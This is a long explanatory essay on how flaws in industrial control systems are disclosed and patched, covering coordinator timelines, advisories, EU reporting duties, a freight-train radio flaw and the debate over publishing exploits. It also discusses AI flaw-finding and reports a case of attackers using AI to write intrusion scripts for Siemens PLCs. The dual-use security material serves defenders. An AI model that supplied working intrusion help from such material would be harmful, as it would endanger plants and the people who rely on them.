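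The norm also suggests that an AI system should have no connection through which it could change the safety system, and that an engineer should treat its work as a draft that goes through the usual checks. Suppose a model calculates the risk for the refinery vessel and counts the operator's alarm as a separate layer that prevents nine accidents in ten. If the alarm shares a sensor with the shutdown, the calculation may understate the risk by up to a factor of ten. A second engineer with the drawings can catch this error. Officials also advise against leaving safety decisions to AI.

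Engineers sometimes have to bypass a shutdown for an hour so they can test the pressure sensor that triggers it without stopping the plant. This is legitimate and routine, but requests for help with it are harder to judge because they can look just like requests from someone who wants the shutdown off for good. A model can usefully explain what a bypass permit should contain, such as a time limit, a named person watching the pressure and ready to stop the plant by hand, and a check afterwards that the shutdown works again. It can leave the steps for a particular controller to the manufacturer's manual and the person who signs the permit.

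## How flaws in control systems are disclosed

Schneider Electric learned of the flaw in its safety controllers because intruders had already used it. Vendors would much rather learn of flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor or to a coordinator, and publishes it once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The process usually ends with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and its severity and lists the affected products and the available fixes or workarounds.

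### From the finder to the plant

Suppose a researcher buys a second-hand PLC, the same model that doses chlorine at the town water works, and finds a way around its password. The researcher can write to the vendor directly. If the vendor doesn't answer, or has never published an address for such reports, the researcher can go to a coordinator, usually CISA for American control systems.

*Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Bean, 2026) describes how a team at Idaho National Laboratory handles reports of control system flaws on CISA's behalf. An analyst checks that nobody has reported the flaw before, opens a case and puts the researcher in touch with the vendor. The vendor tries to confirm the flaw and develop a patch. If it can't produce one, the team looks for measures that system owners can take instead. The researcher tests the fix where possible, and the laboratory can test it if either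 the researcher or the vendor stops cooperating. Both review the advisory before CISA publishes it.

Much of the analyst's work is scheduling. The researcher may have a fixed publication policy while the vendor releases software twice a year, so Bean's team negotiates between them and allows time for plants to install the fix. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the aim is for everyone to publish at the same time. If the researcher published on Monday and the patch came out on Friday, the town would have a publicly known flaw and no patch for four days.

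At some point during disclosure, the flaw gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. A July 2026 guide from CISA and partner agencies, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, distinguishes the flaw, which is the weakness itself, from the CVE, which is the standard identifier and record for a publicly disclosed flaw. A flaw without a number is still a weakness, but a tool that compares a plant's equipment with the catalogue won't find it.

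The advisory still has to reach someone who can act on it. Nobody at CISA knows that the town owns the affected model, so the town probably depends on its contractor to notice the advisory, remember which of twenty customers own that model, and call them.

### ICS-CERT and the 45-day rule

The Department of Homeland Security set up a dedicated team for this work, the Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team (ICS-CERT), in November 2009, according to Trend Micro's *DHS Report Confirms Spike In Critical Infrastructure Cyberattacks*. By 2012 the team was part of a larger federal centre, the NCCIC, which in 2017 combined ICS-CERT's functions with those of US-CERT, its counterpart for general computer security. CISA took over the centre when Congress created the agency in 2018. A CVE record from July 2025, reproduced in OpenCVE's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol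 Weak Authentication* (2025), still lists the assigner as "icscert".

ICS-CERT at first let vendors decide when a flaw became public. Dale Peterson, who runs the S4 conference, had criticised this, and in *SCADA Vulnerabilities* (2012) he welcomed a new policy that let ICS-CERT publish 45 days after first contact, with or without a patch, if a vendor was unresponsive or wouldn't set a reasonable timetable. CISA has kept the rule but now counts the 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor can't delay the deadline by ignoring CISA's emails.

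Under the rule, CISA may publish a flaw after 45 days if the vendor is uncooperative, but it doesn't have to. A vendor that is working hard on a difficult fix can get much longer. CISA also considers whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether owners have some other protection, and how much time owners need to test a patch. It considers the possible effect on public safety too, which can favor either publishing or waiting. If a flaw could endanger a town's water, for example, that is as good a reason to wait for the patch as to warn people quickly.

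CERT/CC, an older coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, normally waits 45 days before disclosing a flaw in any case it accepts, unless it agrees on another date. It considers this deadline hard enough for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help. But it also rejects waiting for a fix before disclosing, because people routinely find and disclose flaws before the vendor has had a fair chance to fix them. Private research firms set their own timetables. Dragos (2022) gives vendors 28 days to acknowledge a report, and Nozomi Networks gives them 30 days to reply.

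Researchers might also worry that a government will keep some of the unpublished flaws it receives for its own hackers. The United States has a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. CISA takes part in that process, but says that flaws reported through its disclosure programme don't go through it.

### Advisories from CISA and from vendors

CISA published 508 ICS advisories in 2025, covering 2,155 numbered flaws, according to the security company Forescout (2026). That was the first year with more than 500 advisories. In 2011, the first full year, there were 67 advisories covering 103 flaws. The total from March 2010 to the end of January 2026 was 3,637 advisories.

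More researchers now examine controllers and more vendors report what they find, so this growth doesn't show that controllers are getting worse. But it makes the advisories harder to use. In 2025, 82% of them were rated "high" or "critical", so the severity rating doesn't help a manager with one maintenance window decide what to fix first.

CISA's advisories also cover a shrinking share of known flaws. Forescout found that only 22% of the flaws that vendors and other coordinators published in 2025 had a CISA advisory, down from 58% the year before. Forescout sells a database built mainly on vendors' advisories, so it benefits from pointing out this gap. But Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reports a similar problem in the water sector, where systems have nearly twice as many flaws as federal records show.

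CISA still issues the first notice of flaws in Siemens products, but in January 2023 it stopped updating those advisories and now sends readers to Siemens for later changes. All five new advisories it released on 12 November 2026 concerned Siemens products (*CISA ICS Advisory / ICS Medical Advisory（2026年11月12日）*, a Japanese bulletin, 2026). Siemens and Schneider Electric publish their own advisories on a monthly schedule borrowed from Microsoft, and their November batch addressed nearly a dozen flaws (Kovacs, *ICS Patch Tuesday*, 2026).

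A plant that reads only CISA's advisories will miss a lot, and should also subscribe to those from the makers of its own equipment. But each vendor decides how to describe its own mistakes. Some are frank, and in 2012 Peterson praised OSIsoft and Emerson for telling customers about flaws that a government assessment had found. Others fix a flaw in an ordinary update without mentioning it, so an owner who installs updates only at planned shutdowns has no reason to install it sooner. WaterISAC suggests that utilities consider a vendor's disclosure record before they buy.

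### Reporting duties in the European Union

Vendors' reporting was mostly voluntary until the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act made part of it compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell products with digital elements in the EU have had to report active exploitation of a flaw in a product and severe incidents that affect the product's security. The duty extends to products sold before that date, which is important for controllers that run for decades.

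According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited flaw or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month. Markovic (2026) confirmed in mid-September, in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, that the online platform for these reports is live.

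Reports under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act go to the authorities, not to the public. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes a confidential system. Brombach (2026) is mistaken in writing, in *CRA Reporting*, that manufacturers must publish a report. The manufacturer notifies ENISA and the response team in its home country, which passes the report to teams in other countries where the product is sold. In exceptional circumstances the home team can delay sharing the report, which is sensible when nobody can fix the flaw yet. The Act separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users.

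A researcher's report doesn't start the 24-hour clock unless there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. The rule therefore wouldn't require a report about the town's PLC until somebody had used the flaw in an attack. It wouldn't have led to a report after the first shutdown at the Saudi refinery either, because nobody recognised the attack. Most of the Act's other requirements, including a duty to have a coordinated disclosure policy, apply from December 2027.

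### Inside one advisory

CISA's advisory *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (July 2025) covers a radio link used by American freight trains. A device on the last car uses the link to report the train's condition to a device in the locomotive, and can apply the rear brakes on command. As with many old plant protocols, the receiving device can't verify who sent a command.

| Part of the advisory | What CISA wrote |
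|---|---|
| Severity | 8.1 out of 10 on version 3 of the scoring system, 7.2 on version 4 |
| Affected products | All versions of the protocol, with a list of devices from three makers |
| Consequence | A sudden stop that may disrupt operations, or brake failure |
| Weakness | Weak authentication, described in one short paragraph |
| Credit | Neil Smith and Eric Reuter |
| Fix | None yet; the railroad association is pursuing new equipment |
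| Known attacks | No reports of public exploitation |

The severity scores are less exact than they look. They use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), whose base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much confidentiality, integrity and availability would be lost. Under the published formula, the version 3 inputs that CISA printed give 9.6, not 8.1. The slightly different inputs in the CVE record do give 8.1.

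The score is also lower because an attacker has to be within radio range. If the attack worked over the internet, the other inputs in the CVE record would give 9.1. The security blog post *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (mbgsec, 2025) complains about this and remarks that CVSS hardly seems designed for control systems. Radio range should count for something because it limits who can attack, but the criticism is fair. The base score has no input for whether anyone might die, so a flaw in a controller gets the same score whether the controller runs a car wash or a chlorine pump.

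SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports history that CISA left out of the advisory. Someone first reported the weakness to the Association of American Railroads in 2005. Smith found it independently in 2012 and spent years working with ICS-CERT to try to get it fixed. Reuter found it again in 2018, and Smith resubmitted the report in 2024. About 70,000 devices need upgrading, and the industry expected to begin in 2026.

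Smith and a CISA official also disagreed about the danger. Smith said an attacker could derail trains. The official told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment, which made widespread attacks less feasible. A railroad manager reading the advisory would not learn about the dispute or the twenty years of delay.

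Some of these omissions are easy to defend. CISA tries to keep advisories neutral and focused on remedies, and it protects what vendors tell it in confidence. A working demonstration would help an attacker more than it would help a railroad. Leaving out the history is harder to justify, because someone deciding whether to wait for the fix would want to know how long the industry had already taken.

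The recommended measures are the weakest part. CISA gave its standard advice to keep equipment off the internet, put it behind firewalls and secure remote access. These measures don't protect a radio link, and CISA noted that an attacker couldn't exploit this flaw remotely. It also told users to contact their device's manufacturer. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, had no software fix planned and no countermeasures for its devices, so it referred operators back to CISA's advisory for general guidance.

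### When the flaw is in the protocol

Siemens and CISA ended up referring users to each other because the advisory system rests on the assumption that a flaw belongs to a product. InfoScan, monitoring and control software used at water plants, is an ordinary case. CISA's *Dorsett Controls InfoScan* (2024) lists one vendor and three affected versions. In November 2026 CISA announced six more flaws in InfoScan, and the remedy was to install version 1.46 (Maldonado, 2026, *CISA halla seis fallos en el controlador SCADA que gestiona el agua*). Owners can check their version number to see whether they are affected.

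A flawed protocol has no single vendor to fix it and no safe version to install. An industry committee maintains the train protocol, and several companies build devices that use it. In the two months after publication, CISA corrected the list of affected devices, removing Hitachi and adding DPS Electronics. An owner who searches for a product by name may miss a flaw recorded under the protocol's name. Giving every product its own CVE would solve that, but it would make one design decision look like dozens of separate mistakes.

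A deadline doesn't help much either. One manufacturer can't fix the protocol, because a locomotive device that requires proof of identity can't work with an old device at the rear that can't provide it. The committee has to change the standard, and then the railroads have to replace equipment at both ends of the train. CISA lists changes to established standards among the reasons to alter a timetable. But if CISA waits for the new standard, owners may go years without a warning, and if it publishes after 45 days, it warns them about a flaw they can't patch.

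Many protocol weaknesses never get a CVE. A PLC that executes any command it receives is working as designed, so a vendor can reasonably say there is no defect to report. The owner's vulnerability scan then shows no problems, although anyone who can reach the PLC can control it.

### Publishing working demonstrations

Frustration with such weaknesses led to the sector's best-known argument about disclosure. In January 2012, a team assembled by Peterson's company, Digital Bond, presented Project Basecamp at the S4 conference. The researchers had tested controllers from several large vendors, including General Electric, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric, and found serious weaknesses, many of them deliberate design choices. They hadn't warned the vendors, and they released some of their attacks as ready-made modules for a popular security-testing toolkit.

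ICS-CERT issued alerts to spread information quickly about flaws that someone had disclosed without coordination, according to its explanation quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2016). Chemical Facility Security News (2015) reports that advisories generally followed some notice to the vendor.

The main argument for Basecamp is that private reports hadn't worked. Peterson argued that the vendors already knew about most of these weaknesses and had chosen not to fix them. Owners kept buying the equipment because a written warning about "weak authentication" is easy to ignore, whereas a plant manager who watches an engineer take over a controller in a few seconds is likely to challenge the vendor. Skilled attackers could find such simple weaknesses themselves, so secrecy mostly kept customers ignorant. The train case supports part of this argument. Smith said that the railroad association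 wanted real-world proof of the danger, which nobody could safely provide.

Critics of Basecamp could accept all of that and still object to releasing the tools. Plants patch slowly, if at all, so a published attack stays useful for much longer than one on office software. Skilled attackers gain little from it, but opportunists, who are far more numerous, gain a lot. Most importantly, the people who bear the risk have no say in the decision. The residents who drink the town's water neither chose the PLC nor refused to fix it.

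Vendors and security researchers both accept that owners of control systems sometimes need a warning about a flaw before there is a patch. A vendors' working group had recommended disclosing exceptionally dangerous flaws even when no fix existed, as Peterson noted in July 2012. That September, the security firm IOActive (2012) challenged vendors to describe any situation in which they should hide a flaw from their industrial customers. It also quoted the usual reply, that malicious people can read whatever is published for customers. The two sides disagree mainly about working exploit tools.

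OT:ICEFALL, which Forescout published in June 2022, described 56 flaws in products from ten vendors, most of them again the result of insecure design. Forescout handled disclosure differently, taking its findings to the vendors and CISA first and releasing descriptions without ready-made attack tools. Vendors and coordinators assigned CVEs to many weaknesses of a kind that had often gone without them. About three quarters of the affected product families held some form of security certification, a fact that is useful to buyers but of little use to attackers.

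ICEFALL found much the same problems ten years after Basecamp. A supporter of Basecamp could say this shows that the industry needed more pressure, but it also means that Basecamp's tools hadn't fixed those problems. Publicity doesn't reliably work either. Reuter disclosed technical details of the train flaw at a large hacker conference in 2018, and according to Smith the railroad association still took no action.

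ICEFALL is the better model for most cases. An owner needs to know that anyone who reaches a certain controller can command it, and one sentence is enough to explain that. Proof from a working demonstration matters when a vendor denies the problem, but the researcher can give it privately to the vendor and a coordinator. The hardest cases come when the coordinator is convinced but the industry does nothing for years.

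### When an AI model finds a flaw

Suppose the researcher with the second-hand PLC asks an AI model to examine its software, and the model finds the flaw. The researcher is still the finder, with the same responsibilities. The model should explain the flaw to the researcher, separating what it has confirmed from what it suspects, and let the researcher decide whom to tell. It shouldn't post the flaw on a public website or email the vendor on its own initiative. If an AI developer runs the search itself, the developer is the finder and needs its own disclosure policy.

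To make a report more useful, the model can check whether the flaw already has a CVE, find the vendor's reporting address, draft the report and suggest protections for owners who can't patch. Accuracy is important because coordinators have limited time. CERT/CC sometimes declines valid reports for lack of resources, so many unchecked reports could keep it from handling one about a flaw that endangers people.

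The number of flaws is a harder problem. If a model finds sixty flaws in one vendor's controllers in a week, the vendor probably can't patch them all well by the same deadline, so it has a better reason to ask for more time. The researcher and vendor could agree on an order for the patches, starting with the most dangerous flaws. But someone else with a similar model may find the same flaws, which strengthens CERT/CC's argument against waiting indefinitely.

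When somebody asks a model about an unpublished flaw, the right answer depends on what they need. The finder may want help with the report, or the vendor's engineer with the patch, and refusing either would delay the fix. Someone else may have heard a rumour about the PLC and want the model to work out the details, which could expose the flaw before owners have any protection. The model can decline that part and still explain how to take the controller off the internet, back up its program and check its key switch, which is probably more useful to a worried plant operator.

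A vendor's engineers may discuss an unpublished flaw with an AI service while they write the patch. If the service keeps that conversation in a memory shared between customers, or uses it to train a later model, it could reveal the flaw to a stranger. AI developers also have a duty to prevent such leaks, because they can't rely on a model to recognise every secret.

An operator is most likely to ask whether a controller has any known flaws. A model that finds no CISA advisory shouldn't answer "none", because the vendor may have published one that CISA didn't repeat, and a controller with no CVEs may still carry out any command it receives. The model would do better to list the sources it checked and when it checked them, and to ask who can reach the controller.

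## Why known flaws stay open in plants

By the time CISA publishes an advisory, the researcher and the vendor have finished most of their work, but plant operators have barely started theirs. Some will install the patch within weeks, while others will run the flawed version for years, often knowingly and sometimes for good reasons.

### From the vendor's patch to the plant floor

The operator screen at the town water works is probably an ordinary Windows computer running a control company's software. When Microsoft releases a Windows security patch, the contractor has to wait for the control company to approve it before installing it.

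The screen is still easier to patch than the PLC, because the PLC can keep dosing while the screen is down for an hour. Like any PLC update, a patch to the PLC needs testing and a planned restart, and the wait for an outage can be long. A refinery that runs around the clock may go years between major shutdowns.

Some plants have to recertify a system after patching it. When a safety controller is patched, engineers have to test its safety functions again. A drug maker typically has to show that its manufacturing process still works as it did when regulators approved it. These checks can take much longer than installing the patch.

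If the patch fails, the town can normally recover by restoring the contractor's backup. But some controllers won't accept an older version once they have a newer one, and then the town needs a spare controller, which it may not have.

In a survey by the security company TXOne, reported by SecurityWeek, 48% of organisations named a lack of staff or expertise as a main obstacle to regular patching, 47% named disruption, and 43% named a lack of vendor support or patch testing. Nearly 60% patch during planned downtime, and 41% wait until the vendor supports the patch.

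SANS suggests that mature organisations consider patching one level of the Purdue model at a time. For example, patching the site's servers may cause little disruption if operators can still use the screens built into equipment at lower levels.

### How long plants take

Few researchers have measured the delay directly. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (2017) covered more than 100,000 industrial devices on the internet, and fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. Owners who leave a controller on the open internet are probably less careful about patches than most, so other plants may patch faster. But these exposed devices were also the ones that most needed patching. In 2025 Rodda and Mavroudis still found exposed devices running versions with critical flaws that had been public for years.

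Companies report patching more often than the measurements suggest. In a 2025 study by the security company Kaspersky, 31.4% of industrial organisations said they patch OT every month, 46.9% every few months and 12.4% once or twice a year. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the measurements, since a company that patches something every month may still leave most of its controllers unpatched.

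Organisations in general are slow to patch too. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which are the ones organisations have most reason to fix quickly. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

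### When there is no patch

Some flaws stay open because no patch exists. In 2025, 25% of advisories offered neither a patch nor any other mitigation, according to Dragos' *Launched*, a summary of the company's annual review (a Dragos press release gives 26%). The problem may be worse for water equipment, since Udinmwen reported that 42% of the flaws found in US systems had no fix.

An owner without a usable patch can rely on a compensating measure, a protection that takes the place of the patch. The town could, for example, take the PLC off the internet or switch off a function that nobody uses. One measure can protect against several flaws, including undiscovered ones. It can also cause problems, for instance if the contractor turns out to need the disabled function in the middle of the night.

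Dragos sorts flaws by urgency. For 2025, it judged that 3% needed immediate action, 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for a compensating measure, and 27% weren't worth fixing (the figures are rounded). Dragos sells this kind of advice, but if its estimates are roughly right, most of a plant's unpatched flaws are not emergencies.

Vendors rarely tell owners which measure to use instead of a patch. For *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) had eight analysts review all 1,391 flaws in CISA's catalogue as of August 2025. Only 13.4% came with a specific alternative to patching, another 5% came with advice too general to carry out, and the rest had neither. Only two of the flaws were in software classed as industrial control software, but Huff and colleagues estimated that 65.4% could plausibly turn up in a plant, because plants also run Windows, web browsers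 and firewalls.

The analysts then tried to fill the gap themselves by matching the way each flaw is exploited to known defences, which produced 252 measures for 198 flaws. The most common was network segmentation, dividing a network so that fewer machines can reach each other. User training scored poorly, since attackers could exploit nearly three quarters of the plant-relevant flaws without anyone at the plant clicking on anything. The analysts rated the measures by judgement and did not test them on equipment, so some may work less well in a real plant.

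### The 35-day rule and the three-day clock

NERC, the body that sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American power grid, allows a utility to leave a patch uninstalled if it writes a dated plan for dealing with the flaw. Under *CIP-007-6*, the grid's main patching rule, a utility must assess new security patches for its more important control systems within 35 days of their release. It then has another 35 days to install each patch that applies or write the plan, so up to 70 days may pass before it does either.

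There is no maximum time for carrying out the plan. NERC accepts a date such as "at next scheduled outage of at least two days duration", and recognises that utilities may put off changes when demand is high or storms threaten. Sometimes patching a running system is a greater risk to the grid than the flaw is. Under the successor standard, NERC's *CIP-007-7*, the utility must still meet its own deadline unless a designated senior manager or a delegate approves an extension. Texas RE's *Security Patch Management*, guidance from the regional body for Texas, still referred to version 6 in 2026.

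The 35 days also don't necessarily begin when the patch comes out. If the control system's vendor has to approve a Windows patch first, the utility may treat the vendor as its source and start counting from the approval. A commentary on Energy Central, a site for the power industry, objects that the rule applies regardless of how dangerous a flaw is. A utility has to process trivial patches on the same schedule as urgent ones, and the trivial ones take time away from more useful work.

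The "three-day clock" is a different rule. Patrick Miller used the phrase in the Ampyx Cyber post of 1 December 2026 on getting control systems off the internet. The clock comes from CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive of 10 June that binds federal civilian agencies. CISA's reasons included the concern that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between a patch's release and the first attacks. The deadline for each flaw depends on four questions:

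- Is the affected equipment publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the equipment, or only partial control?

If every answer indicates the greatest danger, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Other combinations allow three, 14 or 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade, according to Nozomi Networks' *How to Meet the OMB M-26-14 and CISA BOD 26-04 Cybersecurity Requirements*. Agencies must be meeting these deadlines by 7 December 2026.

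Three days would be far too little time to patch a PLC, but CISA's directive also lets an agency comply by disabling the equipment or taking it off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). Taking it off the internet can also lengthen the deadline for the patch, because the deadline depends partly on whether the equipment is exposed to the internet (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*). The directive is therefore closer to plant practice than the three-day deadline suggests. However, plants have many flaws with no patch, and the directive's guidance doesn't address such flaws, as the law firm Wiley points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*.

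CISA expects the three-day deadline to be rare. At one large agency it analysed, 1% of flaws fell under that deadline, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that such deadlines would be frequent and that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

Agencies may not even know what plant equipment they have. The directive covers OT that is part of an agency's information system, which might include the heating controls of a federal hospital. But only seven of 22 agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices, according to a watchdog's study cited in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026). An agency can't check whether a boiler controller is exposed if it doesn't know the controller is there. An industry coalition asked CISA in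 October for a separate directive on OT.

Neither rule binds the town, because NERC regulates the grid and CISA can only encourage water utilities to follow its directive. According to AFCEA, CISA has "strongly" encouraged them to do so.

### 175 days

Suppose a vendor publishes an advisory and a patch for the town's PLC on day 0, and somebody releases a usable attack tool on day 5. If the town installs the patch during its next planned outage, on day 180, anyone who has the tool and can reach the PLC can use the flaw for 175 days.

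Five days is fast. In 2025 the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a public exploit was 24 days, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. The table compares the five-day and 24-day exploits for an office computer that installs the patch on day 14, the PLC, and the same PLC if the town takes it off the internet on day 10.

| Equipment | Exposure if the tool appears on day 24 | Exposure if the tool appears on day 5 |
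|---|---|---|
| Office computer, patched on day 14 | 0 days | 9 days |
| PLC, patched on day 180 | 156 days | 175 days |
| PLC, off the internet on day 10 and patched on day 180 | 0 days | 5 days |

The faster attacker makes a big difference to the office, which used to finish patching before the tool appeared. An unprotected PLC was already exposed for five months, and 19 more days lengthen that exposure by only about 12%. The town loses time to put the compensating measure in place, which is to find the modem and disconnect it. It used to have more than three weeks to do this, and now it has five days.

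Faster patching would help the town much less than disconnecting the PLC on day 10, which avoids 170 days of exposure. If the town brought the outage forward by a month, at some cost, it would still be exposed for 145 days.

The measure is less effective than the table suggests. Somebody could still reach the disconnected PLC through the contractor's laptop, so the town still needs the patch on day 180. A small utility that has gone six months without trouble may be tempted to skip the patch, which is why a dated plan like the one NERC requires is useful.

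The dates also leave out attackers who knew about the flaw before day 0, as the intruders at the Saudi refinery did. And the patch does not stop the PLC from accepting commands from anyone who connects to it.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

AI is adding many more advisories to this slow process. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are You Ready For The Patch Wave?* (2026) warned organisations that the old rhythm of testing and maintenance had changed dramatically.

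The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so they ignore nearly everything that AI finds, which helps a manager with only one maintenance window. The danger can still grow, because if the total number of flaws doubles and the share holds, the number exploited also doubles, from perhaps 700 to about 1,400. The share also depends on how exploitation is counted. Huff and colleagues, using CISA's stricter catalogue, put confirmed exploitation at about 200 flaws a year out of more than 40,000, or half a percent.

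Finding flaws has sped up more than fixing them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and offered it to selected organisations for securing software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 4,866 flaws in the ledger that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers and another 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

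Some of that gap exists because a maintainer who got a report last week hasn't had a fair chance to respond. A flaw that only its maintainer has heard about is also less dangerous than a published one, at least until a disclosure deadline passes. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers use, so it has some interest in showing that a long list of findings isn't enough. Still, a backlog of thousands is a lot for maintainers to work through. For a plant, even the 217 fixes are only a start, because "fixed" in the ledger means that a patch exists, and the town's 180 days begin at that point.

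It is uncertain how much of this will reach controllers. In *Dragos Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure*, Dragos' chief technology officer, Lavender, writes that companies have built and tested most AI flaw-finding on office and internet software. Dragos is using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own monitoring product and has promised to share what it learns, but the announcement included no results.

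### Whether finding more flaws helps

Many people in security hold that finding more flaws always helps defenders, because a flaw can't be patched until someone finds it, and attackers can't use it once the patch is in place. Some object that publishing flaws also helps attackers. The usual reply is that attackers will find the flaws anyway, especially now that they have their own AI models.

Publishing a flaw is mostly the right choice for software that updates itself overnight. In a plant, a patch can come months after publication, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. Whether publishing is still worthwhile depends on how likely they were to find the flaw on their own.

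Suppose attackers who found the PLC's flaw by themselves could use it for three years, or 1,095 days, before anybody noticed and the town patched it. If there is a 10% chance that they would find it, leaving the flaw undiscovered exposes the town for about 110 days on average, while publishing it exposes the town for 175 days. The two are equal when the chance is 16%, and above that the town is better off with publication. If the town disconnects the PLC on day 10, publication exposes it for only five days, and the town is better off with publication once the chance is above about half a percent. The case for publication therefore depends much more on attackers being likely to find the flaw themselves when a plant does nothing until the outage than when it acts quickly.

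The danger of each day of exposure depends on who can exploit the flaw. A flaw that one skilled group keeps secret threatens only the few plants that group cares about, but a public tool threatens every plant that anyone can reach. Publication may therefore help a refinery that a skilled group is already targeting, while harming a town plant that no such group had an interest in.

It's also hard to say how likely attackers are to find a given flaw. They are most likely to find flaws in popular software that anyone can download and examine with a cheap model. To examine an obscure controller, an attacker needs the device or a copy of its software, though both are often sold second-hand. Attackers can also learn from a published patch that a flaw exists.

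Past experience suggests the number of known flaws has less effect on attacks than either side of this argument assumes. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, tracked more than 10,000 internet-connected industrial devices. The number of vulnerable devices kept growing, but the large-scale attacks that researchers had predicted for nearly a decade hadn't come. When attackers did reach American water utilities in July 2026, many of the devices had default passwords or none, according to Greig, so the attackers had little need for a new flaw. Miller likewise sees the year's other incidents as evidence about reachable devices more than unpatched ones.

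Finding more flaws can usually help defenders if the finder thinks about what happens next, but it doesn't always help. A vendor that runs a model on a new controller before selling it can fix the flaws before anyone is exposed to them. Once the controller is in twenty pump houses, the finder should try to work out a compensating measure with the vendor and have it published along with the flaw. The town may be able to unplug a modem even though it can't install the patch by day 5.

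## What AI adds to information that is already public

When CISA publishes an advisory about the town's PLC, the contractor and any would-be attacker can read it the same day, and both can ask an AI model to explain it. A common view is that the model may as well help because the information is already public. The strength of that argument depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI help than without it.

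How much AI adds to public information depends as much on the user as on the information. An engineer with twenty years' experience of controllers may save an hour by asking a model about a manual, while someone who has never seen a programmable logic controller may become able to do something they could not do before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of breaking into a plant from 50% to 55% for each of ten skilled attackers, and from 0.1% to 2% for each of a thousand unskilled people. On average, AI then adds half a break-in by the skilled group and 19 by the unskilled group. A developer that only checked whether its model helped experts would miss nearly all of the extra break-ins. Those break-ins might not cause most of the extra harm, though, because one skilled attacker inside a safety system could do more damage than 19 novices at poorly protected pumps.

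### "It's already published"

The claim that explaining published information adds nothing holds only if the information is public in the form the model gives it, an attacker can find it without much trouble, and an attacker who finds it can use it about as well as one who has had help. People rarely state these assumptions.

Suppose a town's manager, who isn't a control engineer, pastes a public security advisory into a chatbot and asks what it means. Refusing to summarize it would protect nobody, because the summary contains less than the advisory, which an attacker could read in five minutes and which already leaves out any working attack. The manager may learn from the summary that the town owns an affected model and what to ask the contractor. The same reasoning applies to translating the advisory or explaining what "weak authentication" means.

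A model's answer may not be public information even if all its sources are, which is easy to overlook. For example, a manual, an advisory and a conference talk may all be online, but a model that reads them together may work out something nobody has published.

Public information can also be hard to find. An attacker may need days to find a detail deep in an old manual, or may not know to look for it. A model that finds it in seconds saves the attacker that time. This matters little to a patient attacker with one target, but a lot to one who wants to try hundreds of plants before their owners react.

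The weakest assumption is that people who can find public information can also use it. Plenty of people could learn from an advisory that a controller accepts commands from anyone who connects, but very few of them could write software that makes it do something harmful. The others' lack of skill has protected plants from them. If a model writes the software, it supplies that skill, so the help can be harmful even though the flaw was already public. So before deciding whether an answer is harmless, it helps to ask what the person would still have lacked after reading the public sources.

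### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency, Department of Energy, CISA, FBI and EPA described a real case of this in a joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. Attackers had used AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers in the United States, and had disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The targeted models included some safety controllers.

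Although the attackers worked from publicly available information, freely available software and known flaws, the agencies concluded that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools.

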